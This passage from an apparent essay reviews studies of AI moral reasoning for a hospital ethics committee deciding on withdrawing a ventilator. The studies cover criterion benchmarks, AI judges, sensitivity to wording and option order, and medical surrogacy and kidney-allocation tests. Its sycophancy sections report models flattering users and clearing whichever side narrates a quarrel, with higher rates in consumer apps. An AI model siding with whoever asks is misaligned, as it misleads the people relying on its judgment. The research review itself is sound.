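| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
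| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash ahead |

Kilov and colleagues see this as confirming their criticism of tests that highlight the relevant facts. They may be right, but the second experiment changed several things at once. The models' training data may have included the published cases, perhaps with discussion of them, but can't have included the new ones. The baseline lay answers came from a new survey, and the raters were mostly British instead of North American. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant detail. This limitation matters little to a committee, because a real patient's case is both unpublished and full of such detail.

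The results also vary by model. On the new cases, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the lay people at spotting and weighting features. A committee using one of those models would have had no reason to think it better or worse than its untrained members.

The philosophers did no better than the lay participants on any of the five skills. Two features of the study weaken this result as evidence against moral expertise. The researchers picked the best of about five lay answers to each case but the best of only three philosophers' answers, which favored the lay participants. More importantly, lay people judged the answers. If philosophers notice things that most people miss, lay judges may not recognize the improvement, and may even count an unfamiliar point against the answer.

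The raters also didn't agree especially closely. On average, about 73 percent of them chose the more popular answer in a comparison. If eight people chose at random, the average would be about 64 percent. A modest score such as −0.14 therefore rests on weak agreement among people who may not be good judges of the skill in question.

### Scoring answers against philosophers' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, judges answers by checklists instead of preferences. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, and a second expert reviewed every list. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies particular considerations, reasons clearly, connects competing considerations, offers practical help and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (badly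 damaging to the answer).

An answer earns the weight of each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids. Suppose the criteria for the ventilator case were +3 for discussing the patient's chance of waking, +2 for the children's conflicting memories, +1 for the strain on staff and −3 for advising the doctors to mislead the family. An answer that discussed the chance of waking and the strain on staff, overlooked the conflicting memories and advised no deception would earn 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 points out of 9, or 78 percent. It could earn this score whether it recommended stopping or continuing ventilation. To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, Chiu and colleagues had experts write strong analyses for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, and the two sets scored about the same.

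The team tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the models met 81 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48 percent of the criteria for connecting competing considerations. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 41.5 percent, but the individual results average 47.9.) Some omissions were basic. In a dilemma about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients. Claude Opus 4.1 tended to promise a balanced analysis or a "nuanced compromise" instead of giving concrete options, which would be little use to a committee that has to give advice by a deadline.

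On a separate set of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a named moral theory. Their scores averaged about 65 percent with utilitarianism and with Kant's ethics of duty, and about 57 percent with virtue ethics, which concerns good character, and with a theory that bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. A committee that asks a model for several ethical perspectives may therefore get weaker reasoning from some of them.

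Half marks are hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. The strong analyses that experts wrote for the 30 dilemmas averaged 0.53 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, even though other experts had designed the test. These analyses were limited to around 500 words, which leaves little room for 23 points. The main model scores are also based on thinking traces, the text a reasoning model generates before its final answer, and for some commercial models on only a summary of that text. A consideration missing from the trace or summary may still appear in the final answer.

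### When models write the criteria

In June 2026 Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this test had given philosophers and models different tasks. The philosophers listed the points a good answer could make, while the models had to write one answer, and good answers leave some points out. A doctor who explains a recommendation to a family doesn't recite 23 considerations, and nobody concludes that the doctor is unaware of the rest. Lazar had also worked on the study with the cluttered cases, so he wasn't inclined to overrate the models.

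Zhu and Lazar had each model write its own list of criteria, as the philosophers had, for 100 of the same dilemmas. An AI judge then checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list contained.

| Model | Score of the model's ordinary answer | Share of philosophers' criteria in the model's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
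| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The top three are large commercial models, and the other four are small enough to run on a good home computer. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is suspicious. Listing considerations may be easy, or the judge may accept loose matches, so that a general item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" counts as covering several specific ones. Grading lists written for a different dilemma would help show which. If a list about a school dance covered 60 percent of the criteria for a case about medical research, the high scores would be very weak evidence that the models know the relevant considerations.

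Longer lists also have more chances to match. GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with the philosophers' 23. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6 percent with lists about as long as the philosophers'.

The models also added considerations of their own. In 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the lists of 11 large models and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' lists, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They chose dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, so the selection did not favour the models.

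However, many of the models' extra points are about how to reason through any dilemma. Nearly three-fifths fall into two categories, "practical wisdom and framing" and "awareness of uncertainty", which include points such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. Without those categories, the ratio drops to about 1.4 to 1. The philosophers made slightly more unique points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878).

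One dilemma concerns a journalist who must decide whether to write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible accusations of misconduct. Only the philosophers' list included the possibilities that another journalist would write the piece anyway and that the other band members were blameless. Only GPT-5.4's list included the possible bias from the journalist's lifelong love of the band and the option of consulting an editor. All four points are useful, which is good evidence that an AI can add to a list people have made but shouldn't replace it.

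### AI judges and rewritten criteria

According to Zhu and Lazar, the models' ordinary answers scored so much lower than their lists partly because many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. One criterion required an answer to say that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward", but many good answers would describe the problem differently. GPT-5.4 rewrote such criteria in more general terms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This changed 44 percent of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3 percent.

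Some of that rise surely comes from correcting an unfair standard, but a more general criterion is also easier to meet by accident. The rewritten therapist criterion requires only that the answer address the practical implications of declining medication. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 percent. With scores this close, the test is unlikely to help a committee decide which model to trust with a hard case.

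AI systems also did most of the judging. GPT-5.4 wrote its own criteria and answers, decided which of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow, and helped count the considerations unique to each side. Zhu and Lazar partly addressed this by asking three models from different companies to judge how general the criteria were. All three ranked the philosophers' lists last, so the result didn't depend on a single model. But all three may favor the phrasing that language models tend to produce, and adding a fourth model wouldn't reveal that shared bias.

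An open model called GPT-OSS-120B measured coverage. Chiu and colleagues had previously compared its decisions with experts' on whether an answer met a criterion, and it scored about 76 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both false matches and missed ones. That score is decent, but judging whether two lists express the same point is a different task. A few hundred matches checked by philosophers who didn't know which side had written which list would be more convincing than another round of AI judging.

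### Covering considerations and weighing them

A complete list of considerations can leave a case undecided, because the AI and the five members who want to continue ventilation might list the same ten considerations and still weigh them differently. High coverage doesn't show which side weighs them correctly, and the verdict depends on that part of premise 2.

Zhu and Lazar claim that their results are evidence that the models can weigh considerations, because the rewritten criteria include some about connecting and balancing them. But those criteria mostly reward an answer for visibly weighing considerations. An answer that gave two weeks of discomfort more weight than a 60 percent chance of full recovery would have weighed the two, but most people would think it had weighed them badly. Zhu and Lazar concede that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the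 reasons given for it.

Kilov and colleagues came closer by having respondents divide 100 points among the features they had found. On the cluttered cases, no model did this significantly better than the lay respondents, and two did it worse. But lay raters again decided which division was better, presumably by comparing each with their own.

A model can also rank actions from worst to best much as people do and still misjudge how good or bad people think they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral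 ones as better.

These two results are compatible because correlation ignores scale. If people rate three acts at −1, −2 and −3 and a model predicts −2, −4 and −6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is wrong. Differing from the public isn't necessarily a moral mistake. But the ventilator case depends on how much each consideration matters, so a model that exaggerates differences could reach the wrong verdict even if it identifies the right considerations and ranks them correctly.

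### Newer models and whole committees

Companies have since replaced all the leading models in these studies, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poor result on cluttered cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the system a hospital would use in late 2026 would perform. Progress in other fields is a poor guide to how much moral reasoning has changed, because Chiu and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's score on moral reasoning and its scores in mathematics or coding. In several model families, a smaller model beat the largest one, perhaps because it wrote out more of its working.

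Coverage scores can't show much improvement either, because small models already score near the top. The cluttered-case design is more promising. A hospital ethics committee could take a dozen of the hospital's closed cases, remove everything that identifies the patients, and leave the irrelevant details in. Experienced ethicists could then compare a current model's analyses with those of the committee's members without knowing who wrote which. The committee would first need to put both sets of analyses into the same style.

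The hospital should also ask the committee members to work as a group. The human answers in all of these studies came from individuals, but premise 2 concerns a committee of seven. Suppose each member has a 50 percent chance of noticing an important fact in the patient's records. If they read the records separately and their oversights are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.5⁷, or more than 99 percent. An AI that beat every member individually could therefore still miss more than the committee does. But if all seven rely on the same one-page summary that omits the fact, having seven members doesn't help.

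## Whether AI verdicts change when the wording or order changes

A committee can test an AI's verdicts without knowing the right answer by asking about the same case twice and changing only a detail that has no bearing on what the doctors should do. Suppose the AI recommends stopping ventilation when the question lists "stop" before "continue", but recommends continuing when the order is reversed. The recommendations contradict each other, so at least one is wrong.

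*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) set out this method for systems whose answers people can't easily verify, such as strong chess programs and models that forecast events. The method assumes that a right answer exists, which many people doubt for hard ethical cases. But hardly anyone thinks the order in which two options are listed is a reason to switch off a ventilator, so a verdict that depends on the order is poorly supported whether or not a right answer exists. Perhaps both options are acceptable, and an AI that has to name one picks more or less at random. In that case its answer isn't exactly a mistake, but it doesn't help the committee choose.

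Changed verdicts limit how accurate a model can be, just as disagreement limits how accurate a group of experts can be. If a model changes its verdict in 20 percent of cases, at most one of the two verdicts in each of those cases is right, so the model is right at most 90 percent of the time. This limit doesn't show that the committee would do better, because order also affects people's judgments, including those of trained philosophers.

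### Which changes should make no difference

A test of whether wording or order changes an AI's verdict works only if both versions describe the same case. Swapping the order of the options keeps the case the same, and so does labeling them 1 and 2 instead of A and B. If the patient is already on a ventilator, replacing "continue" with "not stop" also keeps it the same, because the two phrases then mean the same thing. Adding a signed refusal of treatment changes the case, so the verdict may rightly change too.

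Whether other changes should affect the verdict is debatable. If the patient's son writes the summary instead of a nurse, the facts may be identical, but a reader could reasonably trust them less. If the summary says that the patient grimaces whenever a nurse clears the breathing tube, instead of "shows signs of discomfort", the new wording may add information or may only make the discomfort harder to ignore. A changed verdict in such cases is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't yet prove a mistake.

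### Reversing the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* included a direct test of whether order changes verdicts. The researchers asked five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4) to choose the worse of two wrongs, each described in one sentence. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers used six sets of 21 pairs, from severe wrongs to mild ones, and showed every pair in both orders.

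Reversing the order changed how the model ranked the principles, or how its choices failed to form a ranking, in 26 of 30 comparisons (five models, six sets each). In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad, and emotional harm moved the opposite way. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with no change in three of its six sets.

The figure of 26 in 30 makes the models look less stable than a count of individual choices would, because a ranking depends on 21 choices and can change if one close choice flips. The researchers also switched off reasoning and read each answer from the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its first word. The result therefore concerns immediate answers, while a hospital would probably let a model reason first.

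The researchers averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, which concealed the problem. In these averages, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any single set. Suppose a model favors "stop" with 90 percent probability when it comes first and 20 percent when it comes second. The average of 55 percent looks like a mild preference for stopping, although the model mostly favors whichever option comes first. A committee should therefore look at the answers to each version separately.

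### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested how adding "not" to a proposal affected models' answers. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether the models agreed with a proposal such as "He should rob the store" or with its negation, "He should not rob the store". Each model answered each version 30 times.

On the medical dilemmas, commercial models agreed with the "should" version 41 percent of the time and with the "should not" version 93 percent of the time. These figures add up to 134 percent, so the models must sometimes have agreed with both. Across all the dilemmas, four small models that anyone can download agreed with "should" 24 percent of the time and with "should not" 23 percent of the time, so they often rejected both. Rejecting both can be coherent, since a person may think an act permissible but not required,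 but human readers who checked 198 responses from the study found only one that took this view.

The same readers found that the agree-or-disagree answers exaggerated the problem. In 13 percent of the responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision. Of 102 answers that counted as endorsing an action, 39 didn't really endorse it. By the readers' standard, endorsement fell from an estimated 34 percent to 26 percent when the proposal contained "not", a much smaller change than the raw answers suggest. The format probably contributed, because models had to state a decision before explaining it and the instructions didn't specify what "agree" referred to. A "disagree" in response to "He should not rob the store" may have expressed disapproval of the robbery.

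Even so, a committee that reads only the decision would be exposed to the full effect. Elkins and Chun warn that when an analyst prepares the question, their "phrasing choices silently determine the recommendation a committee sees". If one member of the ventilator committee asks the AI and reports that it "disagreed", the others need to know what it disagreed with. The minutes should therefore include the exact question and the whole answer.

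Verdicts on medical dilemmas were the least sensitive to phrasing of the seven fields in the study, although each field had only two dilemmas. Reasoning before answering also reduced sensitivity. On a scale from 0 (no change between phrasings) to 1 (complete reversal), Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without it.

### The narrator and the form of the question

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed much more than one word. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. The researchers then rewrote the posts, or kept the posts and changed how they asked for the verdict.

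| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (three runs of the same text) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| A remark for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, placed in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instruction to judge, only the story | 55.0% |

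The first row is needed to interpret the others. Trivial details changed no more verdicts than asking again did, so a committee that asked only once per version could easily mistake chance for an effect of wording. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Some of these rewrites turned "I" into "the main person", and others kept the first person but removed the forum's slang, so models may have been responding partly to the loss of familiar forum language. Across all the rewrites, 58 percent of the verdict changes altered whether the narrator was to blame at all.

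The 55 percent in the last row is less certain, because another model sorted the free-form replies into the five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of them agreed only 66 percent of the time. Even so, models blamed the narrator much less often when they received just the story (9.2 percent of cases) than when they were told to give a verdict first (38.2 percent). A committee member who tells a chatbot about the ventilator case without asking for a verdict may get sympathy and practical advice instead of the ruling that a colleague gets by asking for one.

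Four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the form of the question changed. Verdicts changed more often in unclear cases. When a model had originally blamed nobody, rewriting the post changed its verdict 54 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent when it had blamed only the other party. Ethics committees mostly see cases that others found hard to decide, so they should expect verdicts to change more often than average.

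### Changes that may matter morally

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed features that often affect human judgment. In each of their 302 dilemmas, one option broke a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering it would relieve more vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking option. Question format and option order can't explain this, because the researchers averaged over three formats and both orders.

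They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's answers shifted most when the person affected was a relative or someone else close (12 points), and least when the text spelled out the benefits (8 points). Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift as they did when the details changed.

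Sauter and Schirmer leave open the moral question of whether a model ought to shift its verdict. Many people think it is more excusable to smuggle medicine for one's own child than for a stranger. But a hospital committee owes all its patients the same care. It would want an adviser whose verdict stayed the same when the text said "your father" instead of "the patient", even if the son may properly give his father more weight than a stranger.

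### Siding with whoever tells the story

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user excessively. Researchers first studied it mostly on questions with known answers, where they could see a model give up a correct answer to please someone. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) extended the idea to personal advice. In one example, a forum user had left rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", while the forum's most popular reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. Across eight models, the answers approved of 42 percent of the behavior that the forum had condemned.

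That figure depends on taking the forum's opinion as the correct answer. Describing the same quarrel to a model from each side tests its consistency without needing a correct answer. If the model tells each party that they did nothing wrong and the other did, it has contradicted itself, whoever was right. Researchers call this moral sycophancy.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran this test on 1,000 quarrels in spring 2026. They asked each model the questions through both its consumer app and its API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use.

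| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

These rates probably overstate the contradiction. Models could answer only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault, so verdicts clearing both sides might mean that nobody was at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that a parent went out for drinks without making dinner, and the parent asks whether going out was wrong. A sensible person could excuse both. The ventilator verdicts are harder to reconcile, because "stop" for the daughter and "continue" for the son are incompatible recommendations.

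Because of the gap between app and API, a published API score may not apply to the app that a hospital's staff use. Klem and Peters couldn't identify the cause of the gap, but apps often add hidden instructions about tone. Repeating the question wouldn't have revealed the problem, because a model can side with the narrator consistently. In the apps, 91 percent of the pairs got the same classification in all three runs.

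Long conversations may make AI verdicts less reliable. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, found that models became more likely to endorse the user's moral position as the conversation went on, though the increase was much smaller for Gemini 3 Flash than for GPT-5 Mini. A committee member who gets a chatbot to agree after ten minutes of argument has learned little about the case.

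### Steady and still wrong

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows why training models to give steadier answers may not be enough. The researchers trained a small Google model, Gemma 4, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight competing arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments it judged better. The researchers hoped that a model that argued better would also judge better.

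After training, reversing the options on ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 6.6 percent of pairs, down from 14.3 percent. But its moral sycophancy hardly changed, going from 45.3 to 44.0 percent, and it accepted the user's framing of a situation more often, in 7.5 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent. It also became slightly worse at picking the moral of a fable, a task with a reference answer, where its score fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

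A committee that tested this model only by reversing the options would have seen a large improvement and trusted it more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise, which is the one the user supplies. If the son's summary takes for granted that the patient is a "fighter" who would never give up, such a model might build a firm and well-argued case on that assumption. The experiment covered one small model, and the team ran each version of the training only once, but under two variants of the training the model became firmer without judging better. Without any training, four chosen examples in the prompt cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1 percent, while acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29 percent.

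A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Zhang and Gondara (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested models from two companies on financial questions with known answers. Sixty percent of the wrong answers came from questions that the model answered with high consistency across different versions. In more than three-quarters of those, it gave the same wrong answer every time. Models from both companies showed this pattern.

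Consistency can still be useful evidence that an answer is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, 60 of them consistently. Of the 900 it gets right, 850 are consistent. Then 40 of its 90 inconsistent answers are wrong (44 percent), compared with 60 of its 910 consistent ones (about 7 percent). Inconsistency is then a strong warning, while consistency is only mildly reassuring, since the overall error rate is 10 percent. Nobody can calculate these rates for ethical judgments, because most ethical questions have no answer key.

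### A check for the ventilator case

Suppose the daughter wants the doctors to stop ventilation and the son wants them to continue. The committee's secretary first lists the undisputed facts, including what each child says the patient used to say. The secretary then writes two summaries, one as the daughter would tell the story and one as the son would, and makes sure each contains every listed fact. The summaries should keep the incidental details, because Kilov and colleagues found that models no longer did better than lay people when cases included such details.

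Each summary goes to the AI in four versions, with "stop" listed first or second and the other option worded as "continue" or "not stop". Running the eight versions of the two summaries five times on each of two models from different companies gives 80 answers. Every run should start a new conversation, in the product and with the settings the committee would normally use.

The repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. A model equally likely to give either verdict would give five identical answers one time in 16, so a single unanimous set of five proves little. Forty identical answers from one model would be strong evidence that none of these changes affects its verdict.

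| Pattern of answers | What the committee may do with them |
|---|---|
| Both models say "stop" almost every time | Treat "stop" as a stable opinion and examine the reasons for it |
| Each model is stable, but one says "stop" and the other "continue" | Find the fact or weighting on which they differ, and let neither verdict settle the case |
| "Stop" for the daughter, "continue" for the son | Disregard the verdict, and read the two analyses as the best case for each side |
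| The verdict changes with order or wording | Disregard the verdict without averaging it, and check the listed considerations one by one |
| The verdict varies between identical runs | Treat the model as undecided |

Even the most favorable pattern is far from enough to justify deference. Two models that learned from much of the same text may share a mistake, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent votes. Both may also rely on an assumption in the secretary's list, such as a 2 percent chance of waking that the neurologist has since revised. Rewording the list would not expose that error, but calling the neurologist might. The committee still needs to test whether relevant facts, such as the prognosis, change the verdict, because a model might return "stop" for every patient on a ventilator.

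A failed check is more decisive than a passed one. If the verdict changes with who narrates the case or the order of the options, the committee has no good reason to give it any weight in this case, however well the model scores elsewhere. Under a default rule, whoever typed the question would have determined which side of the committee had to justify itself.

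## How AI performs on questions that hospital and research ethics committees face

Most tests of AI's moral reasoning use family quarrels, dilemmas from newspaper columns or invented examples of wrongdoing. Researchers have also tested language models on the questions that hospital and research ethics committees decide, but they have mostly used paragraph-long versions and have hardly ever tested the models alongside a working committee.

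### A panel of six ethicists

In an early study, *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics* (Balas, Wadden and colleagues, 2024), six ethicists rated GPT-4's answers to eight medical cases on a five-point scale. The answers averaged 4.1, scoring highest for technical clarity (4.7) and lowest for depth and acceptability (both 3.8). The ethicists thought GPT-4 identified the main issues but missed finer points and misapplied some moral principles. GPT-4 is obsolete, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but anyone who repeats the study with a current model will face the same difficulty with the raters.

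Agreement among the ethicists was only 0.54, with a margin of error from 0.30 to 0.71. This figure, an intraclass correlation, estimates the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between the raters and from chance. If six ethicists rated an AI's analysis of the ventilator case 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2 for acceptability, the average would be 3.8, even though three of them found the analysis highly acceptable and three had doubts. Six other ethicists might well produce a different average.

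Agreement could also have been low because all eight answers were about equally good, in which case small differences in taste would account for most of the variation. Either way, the panel couldn't reliably tell the better answers from the worse ones. The panel also rated only GPT-4, so nobody knows whether a committee member's answers would have scored 3 or 4.5. The lead author acknowledged the small number of dilemmas and the select group of ethicists in BMJ's *From bytes to bedside exploring AI in medical ethics* (2023). A published reply, *Large language models in medical ethics* (2024), is subtitled "useful but not expert", and eight cases could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

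### Speaking for a patient who can't

*Can a Chatbot Be a Medical Surrogate?* (Harshe, Goodman and Agarwal, 2025) included a case similar to the ventilator one. It asked if AI should decide whether to withdraw care from a patient near the end of life who could not make decisions and had not named a surrogate, someone to decide on the patient's behalf. All five models answered that nobody should rely on AI alone, and their suggestions included deferring to the doctors or the hospital's ethics committee. Kenneth Goodman, the ethicist among the three authors, disagreed with deferring to either. He said that only a surrogate may decide and that the law typically requires hospitals to find one among the patient's family and friends, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test*. The models were right to advise against relying on AI alone, but they suggested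 the wrong people to make the decision, a mistake a committee could catch by looking up the law.

The other two disagreements are harder to score. In one case, a patient refused robotic surgery, but the surgeon had lost confidence in her ability to operate without the robot. Every model accepted non-robotic surgery as an option, while Goodman wanted the patient to have the standard robotic treatment or go to another hospital. The researchers also asked whether a chatbot could serve as a surrogate. Four models answered no and the fifth gave an off-topic answer. Goodman thought a chatbot might qualify if it could convey what the patient would have wanted. The study compared the models with only one ethicist, and others might agree with the models on either question.

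Goodman's condition turns a moral question into a factual one, and researchers can come close to checking the answers. They can describe a future illness to patients, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict what the patients said. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. However, what people say beforehand about a coma may differ from what they would want while in one, and researchers can't ask them at that point.

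Human surrogates are a low standard for AI to meet. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of hypothetical strokes, found that they predicted patients' choices correctly 76.5 percent of the time, and even that figure overstates their skill. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 percent of the time, but 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been more accurate. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 for this question (0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

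*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* also starts from surrogates' poor record. One proposed remedy, which Brian Earp and others call P4, is a language model that learns from a patient's own earlier treatment decisions. In the ventilator case, P4 would address the question on which the two children's memories conflict. To be worth consulting, it would have to predict the patient's choice better than the children do, and better than a guess based on what most patients want. Harshe and colleagues did not test whether models can predict a patient's choices, because they asked only for the models' opinions about surrogacy.

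### Patient autonomy and leading questions

Mugu and colleagues wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including confidentiality, refusal of treatment and consent for children. They counted the majority view of five physicians as the right answer. GPT-4o matched it in 27 cases, LLaMA 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22, or half. The three models agreed with one another (kappa 0.73) almost as closely as the physicians did (kappa 0.77). A committee would therefore have had little reason to be confident in an answer just because all three models gave it.

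The team then rewrote the prompts, and the scores rose to 39, 40 and 38. These gains are hard to trust, because the researchers kept revising until the number of mismatches stopped falling, apparently on the same 44 cases. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the operation isn't urgent. Gemini's first answer was that the surgeon could proceed, because surgery was in the child's interest. The researchers then changed the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini's answer became no, because a guardian must consent. The new wording supplied the consideration missing from the first answer, and recognizing that consent matters is the difficult part of the judgment.

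Models can also miss what is unusual about a case, which is worrying if they advise on hard ones. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues ran puzzles and medical ethics dilemmas ten times on each of seven models. They found that the models often gave the "expected" answer instead of adapting to the details (paper quoted in Mind Matters, 2025).

### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, choices that earlier researchers had given to people. Each choice involved two patients and one available kidney.

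The first experiment used 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People and models mostly favored younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favored patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favored those with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models matched the human majority when only the number of dependents differed, but not when age and drinking differed as well. These departures from the majority aren't clearly mistakes, because respondents in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's kidney surveys disagreed about whether dependent children should count at all.

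A second experiment compared eight types of patient, each aged 30 or 70, having one drink a month or five a day, and either healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The 289 people and all the models agreed on which two types should come first and which two should come last, but they differed in how they combined age, drinking and health.

| Who chose | What usually decided the choice | Could other facts outweigh it? |
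|---|---|---|
| People | Age | Yes, for example if the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Age | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 | Drinking | No |

Philosophers say a consideration has lexical priority when nothing else can outweigh it. An adviser that gave lexical priority to the chance of waking would recommend stopping ventilation when that chance was 2 percent, even if the patient had signed a request for every possible treatment.

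The third experiment used pairs of patients that had divided people in an earlier study. Models agreed with people on the easy comparison cases, where more than 90 percent of people made the same choice, but often went against the human majority on the disputed pairs. The models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. People were also willing to let having children make up for a patient's serious crimes, but many models were not.

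### Advisers that don't hesitate

The researchers then repeated the first experiment with a coin flip as a third option. People chose it across nearly all the pairs, but the models hardly ever did, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still chose it far less often than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models.

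A firm answer can be reasonable. Someone who thinks dependents are a good tie-breaker doesn't need to flip a coin. It would also be unfair to call a model overconfident just because it repeats its answer while people disagree with each other, since a surgeon asked the same question 60 times would probably repeat the answer too. The coin-flip experiment avoids this unfair comparison because each person could choose the coin.

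Hesitation matters because it shows a committee how close a case is. A 5 to 2 vote, for example, shows that the question is disputed. If an AI says "stop" just as firmly when the considerations are evenly balanced as when they all point one way, the committee can't tell from its answer whether the case is close. Under a default rule, the majority would have to justify itself just as much in close cases as in clear ones.

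Dickerson and colleagues tested whether training could make a model hesitate as people do. They trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on the same people's next ten. When the models had to pick a patient, the best of them, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58 to 77 percent correct, about as good as a simple decision tree. When they could also flip a coin, the trained models began to do so, but mostly at the wrong times. More than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

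### Whether models share doctors' priorities

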